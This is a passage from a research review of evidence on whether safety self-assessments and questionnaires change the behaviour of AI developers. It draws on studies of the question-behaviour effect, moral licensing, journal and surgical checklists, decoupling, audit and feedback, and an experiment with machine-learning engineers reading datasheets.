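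The best experiment on repeated questions has only two of those three groups. In *Response of Sensitive Behaviors to Frequent Measurement*, Axinn, Jennings and Couper (2014) interviewed 200 young women in Michigan about relationships, sex, contraception and pregnancy. They randomly assigned half to answer a short weekly survey on the same subjects for a year, online or by phone. At the end, they interviewed 92 women from the weekly group and 94 from the other group. Miles and colleagues include this experiment among their 43 trials, using a 2016 analysis by Barber and three colleagues.

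The two groups differed significantly on 3 of 36 measures of behavior, when chance alone would produce about two. The women in the weekly group were less likely to report ever using condoms or using them every time, and more likely to report relying on withdrawal. Axinn and colleagues had expected repeated questions about contraception to encourage its use, if anything. One explanation they consider is that women who answered every week got used to reporting accurately and exaggerated less, in which case the questions changed their reports rather than their behavior.

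A year of weekly questions therefore seems to have changed very little. But every woman in the experiment had already completed an hour-long interview on the same subjects, so the experiment compares one round of questions with about fifty. The result would be the same if the questions never had any effect, if the opening interview had changed both groups equally, or if the weekly group had quickly got used to the questions. In an earlier study that Axinn and colleagues cite, asking about sexual activity as often as weekly for two years changed behavior no more than asking once at the start, which leaves the same ambiguity.

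The drinking trials are no clearer about how long the effect lasts. In the 2009 American trial, some students answered a 30-minute questionnaire at the start and again at three and six months, while the others did not. The groups differed at 12 months, but only six months had passed since the last questionnaire, so the difference may be a lasting effect of the first questionnaire or a newer effect of the third. In the Polish trial, researchers repeated the questions once and found no difference.

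### A year between questionnaires

Suppose a company completes a safety self-assessment every January and releases a model every three months. If the decay line is right, the effect drops by 0.23 by the time the April model comes out and by about another 0.07 over the rest of the year, so about three-quarters of the year's decline happens before the first release.

How much the effect's duration matters depends on what the company has to do. A team that runs a safety test by hand must remember it for every release, much as a donor must decide each time to return. If the team instead programs its release system to run the test automatically, the questionnaire only has to prompt them once, and the test will keep running even after everyone forgets the questionnaire. Wood and colleagues found no significant difference between the average effects on one-time behaviors (0.26) and repeated ones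 (0.21), but repeated behaviors like exercise still take effort every time. The studies of long delays did not test changes that continue without further effort.

These studies also don't show whether a second or third annual questionnaire would renew the effect. After a year, the questions might feel fresh again, but respondents might also reuse the previous year's answers.

We can't tell how long the effect lasts by watching companies improve from one annual assessment to the next, because they may be improving for other reasons. Axinn and colleagues ran into this problem when they also followed about 950 women who all answered weekly surveys. Among those who used condoms, the more surveys a woman had completed, the more likely she was to start taking the contraceptive pill. But she was also getting older, and women of that age increasingly take the pill anyway. When the researchers accounted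 for the passage of time, they could no longer detect a separate effect of the surveys. Similarly, a company on its third annual assessment has had two years since its first to learn from customers, regulators and accidents.

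## Why do questions change behavior, and when do they fail or backfire?

Nobody has shown why asking people about a behavior would change it. Psychologists have three main explanations: a question may bring people's attitudes to mind, make them uncomfortable about falling short of their own standards, or get them to rehearse the behavior mentally. Each has some experiments in its favor, but reviewers who compared results across the whole literature found little support for any of them.

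Asking people about a behavior seems to affect it most when the behavior is easy and everyone approves of it, and to have almost no effect when the behavior is risky. In a few experiments, asking people about a vice led them to indulge in it more.

These explanations imply that a safety questionnaire would affect different AI developers differently. If questions work by bringing attitudes to mind, a questionnaire won't get an engineer who thinks safety tests are a waste of time to run more of them, and it may even make that engineer run fewer. If questions work by causing discomfort, they should have the most effect on teams that know they have fallen short.

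### Bringing attitudes to mind

An engineer can approve of safety tests and still not think about them on the day of a release. Asking about the tests makes that attitude more *accessible*, meaning that it comes to mind more readily, and people are more likely to act on accessible attitudes. If questions work this way, asking about a behavior should encourage it in people who like it and discourage it in people who dislike it.

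Morwitz and Fitzsimons found this pattern with candy bars in 2004. As Spangenberg and colleagues describe the experiment, asking people about their intentions toward candy bars in general made them more likely to choose bars they liked and less likely to choose bars they disliked. But Spangenberg and colleagues found three experiments that compared this explanation with a rival, and the results of all three favored the rival. This explanation also doesn't easily account for effects that last for months, since an attitude that comes to mind easily now probably won't still do so months later.

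Wood and colleagues could not test the idea directly across their 116 results because too few researchers had timed how quickly people's attitudes came to mind. Instead, independent raters judged how favorable each group of participants probably was toward the behavior, and the reviewers multiplied that rating by the share of people who had answered the questions. Effects were slightly larger where this index was higher (0.05 per unit, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10). However, the index explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies, and the link was no longer significant when the analysis included other study features.

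### Discomfort at inconsistency

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs about how they should act. A question about flossing reminds people that they ought to floss and that they haven't been doing it. They can relieve the discomfort by starting to floss. If dissonance explains why questions change behavior, the change should be larger when failing to act would feel worse, and smaller when people have an excuse.

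The indirect evidence that dissonance explains the effect is mixed. Wilding and colleagues' 2016 review cites an experiment in which people who had affirmed their own worth, which is known to reduce dissonance, reacted less to the question. In another, people with a strong preference for consistency reacted no more than anyone else, although they should have reacted more if dissonance were the cause. Wood and colleagues had raters estimate how uncomfortable each study's participants would have felt about not following through. Studies with higher estimated discomfort had slightly smaller effects (−0.05, interval −0.12 to 0.01).

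In a bowel-screening experiment described in the same 2016 review, some people got a questionnaire about screening, some got it with an offer of £5 for returning it, and some got a questionnaire about something else. The payment gives people a reason for having answered, so it should reduce any dissonance and weaken the questionnaire's effect. As predicted, 97.8% of people who got the screening questionnaire without the offer returned a test kit, compared with 94.3% of those offered £5 and 94.5% of those who got the unrelated questionnaire. (These rates are so high that they presumably cover only people who sent the questionnaire back.) But in the meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, studies that paid participants had larger effects, averaging 0.36 against 0.19 for the others.

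The most direct test is the 2019 online trial by Wilding and colleagues, in which answering a standard health questionnaire made no significant difference compared with answering questions about shopping. A third group answered the same health questions after reading a message about how much disease people could prevent by living healthily, which ended with "Make the healthy choice!" Four weeks later, this group reported more exercise, flossing, and fruit and vegetables than the standard questionnaire group (p = 0.04), and about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the shopping group.

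The researchers took this as support for dissonance, but that conclusion is too strong because no group read the message without answering the questions. The message might have worked just as well alone, as ordinary health advice. People who had just been urged to be healthy may also have been more inclined to say they were.

### Mental rehearsal

Sherman, who discovered the effect, thought that people who predict a behavior form a mental script of it, which comes back to them when they get the chance to act. Later researchers added the idea of *fluency*, the ease with which people think about something they have thought about before. People might mistake this ease for a desire to act. On this view, questions should work best when the behavior is easy to picture and the question closely matches it.

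Janiszewski and Chandon tested this with ice cream in 2007. They asked some people about one unfamiliar brand, others about two, and others about ice cream in general. Only the question about a single brand affected behavior.

That result hasn't held up across the literature. Wood and colleagues found *smaller* effects for behaviors that raters thought would be easier to picture (−0.11, interval −0.20 to −0.02). They found no link between the size of the effect and how closely the question matched the behavior. Spangenberg and colleagues didn't find one either, even though all the explanations they considered predicted it.

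Spangenberg and colleagues also sorted the explanations into four families, adding motivation, in which a question activates an intention that stays active until the person carries it out. They counted how many of each family's predictions the data supported: 7 of 12 for consistency (which includes dissonance), 5 of 10 for motivation, 2 of 7 for fluency and 2 of 8 for attitudes. These counts are a poor basis for choosing between the explanations, because two of the five successes for motivation were predictions that some feature would make no difference, which noisy data can easily seem to confirm.

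Still, weak support from meta-analyses doesn't rule these explanations out, because the reviewers mostly had to rely on outsiders' guesses about what participants thought and felt. According to Wilding and colleagues, no published study had measured dissonance directly and tested whether it produced the effect as of 2016. Different explanations may also be right in different settings.

### When the effect is larger

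A *moderator* is a feature of the question, behavior, people or setting that makes the effect larger or smaller. Wood and colleagues tested about twenty. The table shows the contrasts most relevant here, with the number of tests in brackets.

| Feature | Larger average effect | Smaller average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Predictions: 0.29 (85) | Intentions: 0.12 (15) |
| Setting | Laboratory: 0.38 (44) | Field: 0.17 (72) |
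| Participants | Students: 0.31 (76) | Non-students: 0.12 (27) |
| Questions about anticipated regret | Not included: 0.26 (106) | Included: 0.08 (10) |
| Behavior | Health: 0.29 (37) | Risky or undesirable: −0.05 (18) |

This table doesn't establish that a safety questionnaire should ask for predictions and never mention regret, because it compares studies that differ in many ways at once. For example, every study that asked only about intentions took place in the field, and most had long delays before anyone measured the behavior. The gap between 0.29 and 0.12 may therefore have little to do with the wording. The gap also isn't statistically significant, and a 2016 review by Wilding and colleagues, which used a different set of studies, found almost none (0.25 for predictions and 0.23 for intentions alone).

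The regret result is even more doubtful. Regret questions didn't lower the response in the two cancer-screening experiments that randomized who got them, which counts against Wood and colleagues' suggestion that people may find such questions manipulative and resist them. The 0.08 is probably due to researchers tending to use regret questions in mailed health surveys, which have small effects anyway.

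Wood and colleagues built a single model to deal with this overlap, and only three features still made a difference in it: how safe and socially approved the behavior was, how difficult it was, and whether the participants were students. These explained less than 1% of the variation between studies, so they are little help in predicting the effect of a particular questionnaire.

The result for difficulty is the most relevant to AI developers, because many safety measures are hard work. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.06 smaller for each extra point of difficulty. The decline wasn't steady, since the effect was medium-sized for the easiest behaviors and small at every other level. Spangenberg and colleagues, who rated how much effort each behavior took, found no relationship between effort and the size of the effect (p = 0.79).

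The reviews also conflict on the effect of asking questions face to face. Wilding and colleagues found in 2016 that questions worked best this way, with an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.06 by mail. Spangenberg and colleagues found that face-to-face questions reduced the behavior, but they had only five such studies, three of them from one paper.

There is no sign that asking more questions helps. Wood and colleagues found no significant link between effect size and either the number of questions about intentions and predictions (p = 0.36) or the total number of questions about the behavior (p = 0.11). But most researchers asked for only one intention or prediction, and the average total was about six questions, far fewer than the 106 on Canada's form. The 102-item health questionnaire in the 2019 trial is closer in length, and it had no significant effect unless the message came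 first.

Wood and colleagues estimate that field trials with unpaid adults who aren't students have effects between 0.10 and 0.20. Of their estimates, this one is for the setting most like an AI company, but it is probably too high because they included only published studies.

### Asking about vices

The average for risky behaviors, −0.05, is close to zero, and the minus sign doesn't mean that questions about them backfire. Wood and colleagues counted a decrease in the behavior as negative when the question asked whether someone would do it, such as take drugs, but as positive when the question asked about avoiding it. The average combines both kinds of question.

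However, the results behind that average vary more than those for any other kind of behavior (I² = 84%). According to Spangenberg and colleagues, students cheated less on a test when researchers had asked them about cheating, but illegal drug use increased when researchers had asked about it.

*License to Sin* (Fitzsimons, Nunes and Williams, 2007) offers an explanation for the increases. The researchers studied "vice behaviors", such as skipping class and drinking, which people find attractive at a gut level but disapprove of when they think about them. People who answered questions about how likely they were to do these things later did them more than people who hadn't. The researchers concluded that reporting an expectation gives people a kind of permission. The outcome was different when they gave people "defensive tools" that drew attention to their disapproval.

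AI developers have vices of this kind. An engineer may believe that every model needs a full review and still be tempted to skip one the night before a launch. Asking how likely the team is to skip a review under deadline pressure might make skipping it seem normal. Nobody has tested this. The risk is probably minor for most safety questionnaires, because they ask mainly about safeguards and system features rather than temptations.

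### Moral licensing

A questionnaire about good practices might also backfire through *moral licensing*, the tendency of people who have just done something good, or shown that they are good, to behave worse afterward. For example, a company that has described its excellent safety program to a government might then feel freer to cut corners.

The idea became popular after experiments that Monin and Miller published in 2001. In one, people chose among five job applicants, one of whom was clearly the best. For some, that applicant was a woman or a Black man. These people were later more willing to say they preferred a man or a white person for another job, as if their earlier choice had proved they weren't prejudiced.

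In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment online with 932 Americans and a preregistered plan. The effect was close to zero for race (between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom they counted) and clearly in the opposite direction for gender (between −0.50 and −0.38). *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* also found that people who first had the chance to turn down small bribes weren't more likely to accept large ones later.

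Later meta-analyses have also estimated smaller licensing effects. The earliest found an average effect of 0.31. In 2019, Kuper and Bott corrected for publication bias using two methods, which gave estimates of 0.18 (interval 0.06 to 0.29) and −0.05 (interval −0.26 to 0.16). The next review found an uncorrected average of 0.11.

The most useful analysis is *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average licensing effect was 0.21, but it was 0.26 in published results and 0.02 in unpublished ones. The paper then sorted the results by whether anyone was watching the participants.

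| Was anyone watching? | Average licensing effect | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Yes, explicitly | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If this is right, people relax after proving their virtue to others, but not after proving it only to themselves. It would also explain why online replications keep failing. But the figure of 0.51 comes from only 11 results with 546 people, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79.

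This is still a reason for some concern about public questionnaires. A company that answers one has an audience, and many of its answers describe what it intends to do. Rotella and colleagues found an uncorrected average effect of 0.53 when people had only stated a good intention, although that comes from just five results. But in these experiments one person does two tasks in a row, whereas a company may make a risky decision months after answering a questionnaire, with different people involved.

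The nearest evidence from professionals comes from scientists. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an experiment in which some researchers did a writing task meant to remind them of their own ethical standards. They were no less willing to use questionable methods than researchers who did a different writing task about ethical norms, and they were more inclined to rationalize using such methods if they ever did. The experiment measured attitudes, not conduct, so it shows at most that affirming their ethics can make researchers more inclined to excuse questionable methods.

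### An incident report and a delayed release

No experiment has tested whether asking developers questions leads them to report more incidents or delay more releases. Any claim about how the moderators affect these two decisions is therefore an inference from studies of students and patients to engineers and executives.

Suppose a safety questionnaire asks whether the team will report serious failures of its system. Filing a report takes perhaps an hour, most people in the company approve of it, and the engineer answering the question may not need anyone's permission. Questions seem to work best for behaviors like this, so the effect could be near the top of the range from zero to 0.1 that the randomized trials suggest.

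A questionnaire might ask whether the company will delay a release if a safety test goes badly. A delay may cost the company millions of dollars and let a competitor launch first, and colleagues will disagree sharply about it. The person who fills in the form usually can't order a delay, so even if the question makes them uncomfortable, the discomfort doesn't affect the person who decides. The best guess is that the question has about zero effect on whether the company delays.

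One result points the other way. For their 2016 review, Wilding and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Wood and colleagues and found that difficulty was associated with larger effects in studies where raters thought that failing to act would be extremely uncomfortable. A chief executive who has personally promised to delay an unsafe release might be in that position. But the researchers found this pattern after an earlier analysis had shown no role for dissonance, and it depends on outsiders' ratings of how participants would have felt. The idea is reasonable to test, but this result is too weak a reason to feel reassured by a company's promise to delay.

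## What happens when other professions have to assess themselves?

Scientists and surgeons who have to assess their own work often change what they report about it, but there is much less evidence that they change the work itself. The most reliable improvements come when somebody else measures what professionals do and shows them the results, though these improvements are usually small.

Unlike most people in the psychology experiments, an employee who answers a safety questionnaire for an AI company usually can't act on it alone.

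### From one employee to a whole company

Suppose a policy manager is filling in a safety questionnaire and has to say whether the company tests each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The company doesn't, and the question convinces the manager that it should. For that to happen, the manager has to raise the matter, the head of research has to agree, someone has to find the money and staff, and the engineers have to run the tests.

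Some of the effect disappears at every step. Take 1,000 companies in this position, and assume that the question leads 30 managers to push for the test who otherwise wouldn't have. (This is the 3 in 100 from the lower estimate for people acting alone.) If half of the research heads agree, 60% of the agreed tests get a budget, and engineers follow through on two-thirds of those, the number of extra companies that run the test is:

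30 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 6

These three steps reduce the effect from 30 companies in 1,000 to 6, or from 110 to 22 using the higher estimate. The fractions are invented, but the true ones would multiply in the same way. Even if nine in ten proposals survived each step, more than a quarter would fail at one of the three.

In some companies, fewer people stand between the person who answers the self-assessment and the person who can act on it. A chief executive who answers the questions personally can order a missing test that afternoon, and a board that reads the answers may ask why there isn't one. Having to go through other people makes a change less likely, but a change the company does make may matter more than one person's, because it can apply to every later model.

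In households too, the person who answers a survey can often act on it, because they help decide how to spend the money. *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates* (Zwane et al., 2011) reports five field studies that randomly assigned people to be surveyed or not, then measured their behavior without relying on self-reports. In the three health studies, people who had been surveyed were more likely to use water treatment products or take up medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, the survey had no detectable effect on borrowing.

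Zwane and colleagues suggest that limited attention explains the difference. People may not think much about dirty water until someone asks about it, but a family that needs a loan is probably already thinking about money. If the same is true of companies, a questionnaire should help more with safeguards they have overlooked than with those they have rejected as too expensive. This is a guess, because small loans are the closest these studies come to business decisions.

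### A checklist that nobody checked

The best test of self-assessment among scientists took place at the journal *PLOS ONE*. Papers about animal experiments often leave out details that readers need, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to treatments at random. The ARRIVE guidelines, which a group of experts published in 2010, list what these papers should report. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but endorsement alone had not improved reporting much.

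Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether requiring a checklist would improve compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts that *PLOS ONE* received between March and June 2015 into two groups. For 845, the journal emailed the authors an ARRIVE checklist and required them to list the page where each item appeared before the manuscript could proceed. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

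The requirement was weakly enforced. A paper went forward even if its authors ignored two requests, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

Trained assessors, who didn't know which papers had come with a checklist, scored the 672 papers the journal accepted. No paper in either group reported everything on the list. The median paper reported 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers described the animals' living conditions, such as their lighting and food, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

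The trial could easily have missed smaller improvements. Hair and colleagues designed it to detect large ones, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, and corrected strictly for testing many items. Reporting rose on 29 of the 38 items and fell on six, with an average gain of about 2.5 percentage points. This may reflect a slight general improvement, although the items come from the same papers and so tend to rise and fall together. The checklist also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

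Researchers saw the checklist only after finishing their experiments, so they could add a sentence about the lighting in the animal house but couldn't go back and randomize the mice. The trial could therefore detect changes in what they reported about those experiments, but not in how they conducted them.

### A checklist with editors behind it

The *Nature* journals got a bigger response. From May 2013, they required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their manuscripts. Hair and colleagues describe the editors as substantially involved.

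*Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 443 papers from these journals with 436 from other publishers, matched by topic and date. The researchers looked for four things:

- randomization
- blinding, which means that the people running the experiment or measuring the results don't know which animals got the treatment
- a calculation of how many animals the study needed
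- any animals left out of the analysis

Before the change, none of 203 animal studies in the *Nature* journals covered all the relevant items. Afterward, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. In the other journals, 1 of 164 did before the change and 1 of 189 did after.

Most of this improvement was in disclosure. A paper met the standard if its authors either reported using a safeguard or wrote that they hadn't. The share of animal studies that reported blinding rose from 4% to 23%. Among studies that didn't report blinding, the share that mentioned it rose from 2% to 55%. The share that reported calculating how many animals to use rose from 2% to 15%, and among the others, the share that mentioned such a calculation rose from 2% to 58%.

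Even the rise from 4% to 23% may overstate how much practice changed, since some scientists had probably used blinding before without reporting it. The researchers say that experimental design improved much less than reporting did.

Admitting a shortcoming is still useful. A reader who learns that a study wasn't blinded can trust its result less, and a customer who learns that an AI company hasn't tested its model for some danger can choose a different model.

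The *Nature* comparison isn't randomized, so something else at those journals, such as peer reviewers becoming stricter at the same time, may have caused the change. The other journals show there was no similar jump across science as a whole, but few of them resembled *Nature*.

Another comparison suggests that urging researchers to be more rigorous isn't enough. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* describes software that scores how many such details a paper reports. *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points over a few years around the introduction of its checklist. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published several reports calling for more rigor, but its average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

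### Surgical checklists

A surgical team goes through its checklist while there is still time to act on it. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team checks aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for instance, that they have the right patient, that they have given any antibiotics the patient needs, and that no sponges are missing.

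*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and the United States. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom the team carried out all six of the safety steps tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. This is clear evidence that practice changed, though teams still missed at least one step for more than 40% of patients.

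These hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local project leader and the support of its management. The researchers first measured each hospital's performance and told the local leader where it fell short. They also provided a training video, held a teleconference with each team and visited every site.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist, across 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

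The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario, since the interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the observed drop was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth the effort. But the interval rules out a reduction close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

Part of the difference may be due to the patients. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the earlier study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Four of the earlier study's eight hospitals were in poorer countries and had fewer safety routines to begin with. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the fall in deaths was smaller (from 0.9% to 0.6%) and not statistically significant, though complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1%.

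The way hospitals introduced the checklist may also matter. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational program. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits involved either extensive team training or much broader checklists.

The 2009 study may well have overestimated the benefit, too. It had no comparison group, and the hospitals knew that researchers were studying them. People often work more carefully when they believe someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the operating room didn't change their conclusions, but staff may have felt watched even when the collector was elsewhere.

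Complications fell significantly at six Ontario hospitals and rose significantly at three. If only the six had published their results, a weak checklist program would have looked like a great success.

### Decoupling and box-ticking

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted this in an editorial. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the checklist was also mandatory but staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations, which gives some reason to share his doubt.

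Organizational researchers use the term *decoupling* for a gap between an organization's formal policies and reports and its daily work. The classic account, John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argues that organizations adopt the procedures outsiders expect because doing so earns them legitimacy and resources. Following those procedures closely might disrupt the work, so organizations keep the two apart.

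Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. If a hospital has to report only whether a team used the checklist, a nurse can honestly say yes even if the surgeon rushed through it while everyone else was busy. An AI company can truthfully say that it has a policy for shutting down a dangerous model, even if none of its engineers has read it.

Box-ticking is a closely related problem, in which people filling in a form pick an acceptable answer without checking whether it is true. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* describes 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to comply with the ARRIVE guidelines and none came close. Three papers included a completed checklist, but the answers didn't match the papers. For example, authors had marked information about the animals' health or welfare as "not relevant".

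Three checklists are very few, but there is similar evidence from clinical trials. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* reports that Blanco and colleagues compared the checklists trial authors had submitted against their published papers. Checklist and paper agreed for only one of six studies.

Wrong answers may also come from ignorance. The researchers who examined the three animal checklists thought the authors had either spent very little time on them or known little about animal welfare. *Knowledge translation of research findings* cites evidence that healthcare professionals, too, often overestimate their performance by around 20% to 30%. The threat of penalties might stop careless answers, but it won't help someone who sincerely believes the work is fine.

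Defenders of self-assessment reply that enforcement can prevent decoupling, and studies of American factories give them some support. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that audit themselves, report the violations they find and correct them. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

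*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a companion study by Short and Toffel, examined which facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act kept such commitments. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

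Factories chose whether to report themselves, so those that did may have been planning to improve anyway. The studies are still the closest match here to an AI company's situation, because factories also have managers, budgets and competitors. They suggest that self-audits work best when added to inspections, and that they are least effective at the facilities that most need them.

### Measuring the work

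*Audit and feedback* takes much of the judgment away from the professional. Somebody measures what a doctor does, such as how often she prescribes antibiotics for a cold, and shows her the result, usually beside a target or her colleagues' results. Health researchers have studied it heavily for decades, so the evidence is unusually good.

*Audit and feedback*, the latest Cochrane review of medical research, covers 292 randomized trials up to June 2020. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and reported yes-or-no outcomes, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the outcomes didn't improve or got worse, and another quarter improved by more than 8.6 points.

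The average improvement was larger, at 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), partly because a minority of programs did very well and partly because Cochrane gave larger trials more weight. The corresponding odds ratio of 1.47 converts to a standardized effect size of about 0.21, more than three times the 0.06 that Miles and colleagues found for asking people questions about their health behavior.

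The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of feedback, because more than half of the groups in these trials also got education, and some got reminders. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderately certain and found that programs with more of these extras had larger effects.

Successive Cochrane reviews have also reported smaller and smaller median effects. The median was 7 points in the 2003 review, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, and 4.3 points in the next decade's, according to *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*. The newest review reanalyzed the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the decline is some reason to doubt that the effect is large.

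Cochrane also compared programs with different features:

| Feature of the program | Link with the size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Measures the individual's own work, not the team's | Larger |
| Compares people with top performers or a benchmark | Larger |
| Compares people with the average of their peers | No significant difference |
| Involves a respected colleague whom the recipient knows | Larger |
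| Includes a specific plan for improvement | Larger |
| Measures more things | No significant difference |
| Repeats the feedback | Smaller |

These comparisons are between trials, so they can mislead. For example, researchers may repeat feedback mainly when a problem is hard to fix, which would make repetition look harmful. Head-to-head trials do support two of the conclusions, that it helps to show people how they compare with their peers and to point them to the most important problems.

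The first row counts against company-wide safety scores. No particular engineer can tell from a low score for an entire company what to do, and everyone can assume that somebody else is at fault.

Feedback also worked better where performance was initially poor, while the factories with poor records were the least likely to keep their commitments. Both results can be true because a doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics has plenty of room to improve and usually no strong reason to resist, whereas a factory that has broken the rules for years may have decided that breaking them is cheaper. An AI company with weak safeguards could be in either position, and which one can't be identified from its questionnaire answers alone.

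### What separates the successes from the failures

Self-assessment seems to work when someone checks it. Nobody read the *PLOS ONE* checklists, and Ontario relied on hospitals to count their own checklists. Editors were involved at the *Nature* journals, and researchers measured the eight hospitals' performance and told them where it fell short.

But the studies also differ in quality:

| Program | Outside involvement | How researchers measured the effect | Result |
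|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* checklist | Requests only | Random assignment | One of 38 items improved |
| *Nature* checklist | Editors | Before and after, with other journals for comparison | Much better reporting, somewhat better design |
| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | Training, measurement and feedback | Before and after | Fewer deaths and complications |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Public reporting of the hospitals' own figures | Before and after, nearly every hospital in the province | No significant change in deaths or complications |
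| Audit and feedback | Someone measures the work | Random assignment | Small improvement on average |

Both checklists that seemed to work were tested in before-and-after studies, which tend to exaggerate benefits. The only checklist tested with random assignment had almost no effect. If there were no other evidence, the safest conclusion would be that checklists appear effective in weak studies.

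Randomized trials provide some further evidence for outside checks. Audit and feedback has a modest but real effect in such trials. Hair and colleagues cite a 2011 randomized trial by Cobo and colleagues in which checking manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review significantly improved them. *PLOS ONE* left out a similar step. The case for outside checks therefore doesn't depend on the *Nature* journals or the eight hospitals, although no trial here randomly assigned people to fill in the same checklist with and without a check.

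Timing probably matters too. Surgeons can still give a missing antibiotic when they reach that item on the checklist, but scientists submitting a paper can only describe what they did months ago. Surgical teams can also act on the checklist themselves, without going through a manager or waiting for a budget. These explanations fit the results, but Ontario's surgeons had both advantages and still showed no clear improvement.

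If an AI company fills in a safety questionnaire about a finished model and nobody checks its answers, it is in much the same position as the *PLOS ONE* authors. The questionnaire will most likely add only a few sentences to the model's documentation.

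## What have experiments with software and machine learning developers found?

Telling software developers to make a particular feature secure has a large effect on the code they write. Asking them to write a plan first has a much smaller effect, and showing them a code of ethics has made no detectable difference to what they say they would do.

None of these experiments examined what developers built after completing a safety self-assessment. The most similar tasks developers did were reading someone else's completed questionnaire, filling in a document with set headings, and writing a plan. Most of the experiments were small, and most took place before developers handed much of their work to AI agents.

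### Noticing a problem

A datasheet is a document that answers standard questions about a dataset, such as how its creators collected the data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed datasheets partly to reduce unwanted bias in systems trained on the data. A datasheet is close to a self-assessment when the dataset's creators fill it in.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether reading a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset, helps engineers notice ethical problems. The 23 participants, eight of them students, all worked with machine learning. They received a request from a fictional chain of jewelry stores that wanted cameras to recognize repeat thieves and spot suspicious behavior, along with 171 sample photos. Boyd had chosen the photos so that most showed white people and most showed men. Eleven participants also received a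 datasheet stating that the photos were imbalanced in this way and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. Everyone then spent about 25 minutes planning the project and thinking aloud.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is weak evidence that the datasheet helped, because with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five (p ≈ 0.22 by Fisher's exact test). Three of the seven first raised an issue while looking at the photos or the store's request, not the datasheet.

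Boyd then interviewed the participants. The interviews are more relevant to self-assessment because they, too, consisted of questions. Twelve participants had not yet mentioned an ethical issue. Four did when Boyd asked general questions, such as what a model trained on these photos would be useful for, and seven more did when Boyd asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. The remaining person never mentioned one.

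Nearly everybody named a problem when asked directly. Some may have noticed it earlier but thought it irrelevant to the task. The issues were also not hard to find in July 2020, when protests about race and policing were in the news. Boyd suggests that simply asking developers about ethical issues could help a good deal, but warns that if the question became routine, they might eventually answer "no" out of habit.

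All of this evidence is about what participants thought and said. The four who suggested replacing the dataset all had the datasheet, but no participant had to build the system or persuade a client to pay for better data.

### Saying what they would do

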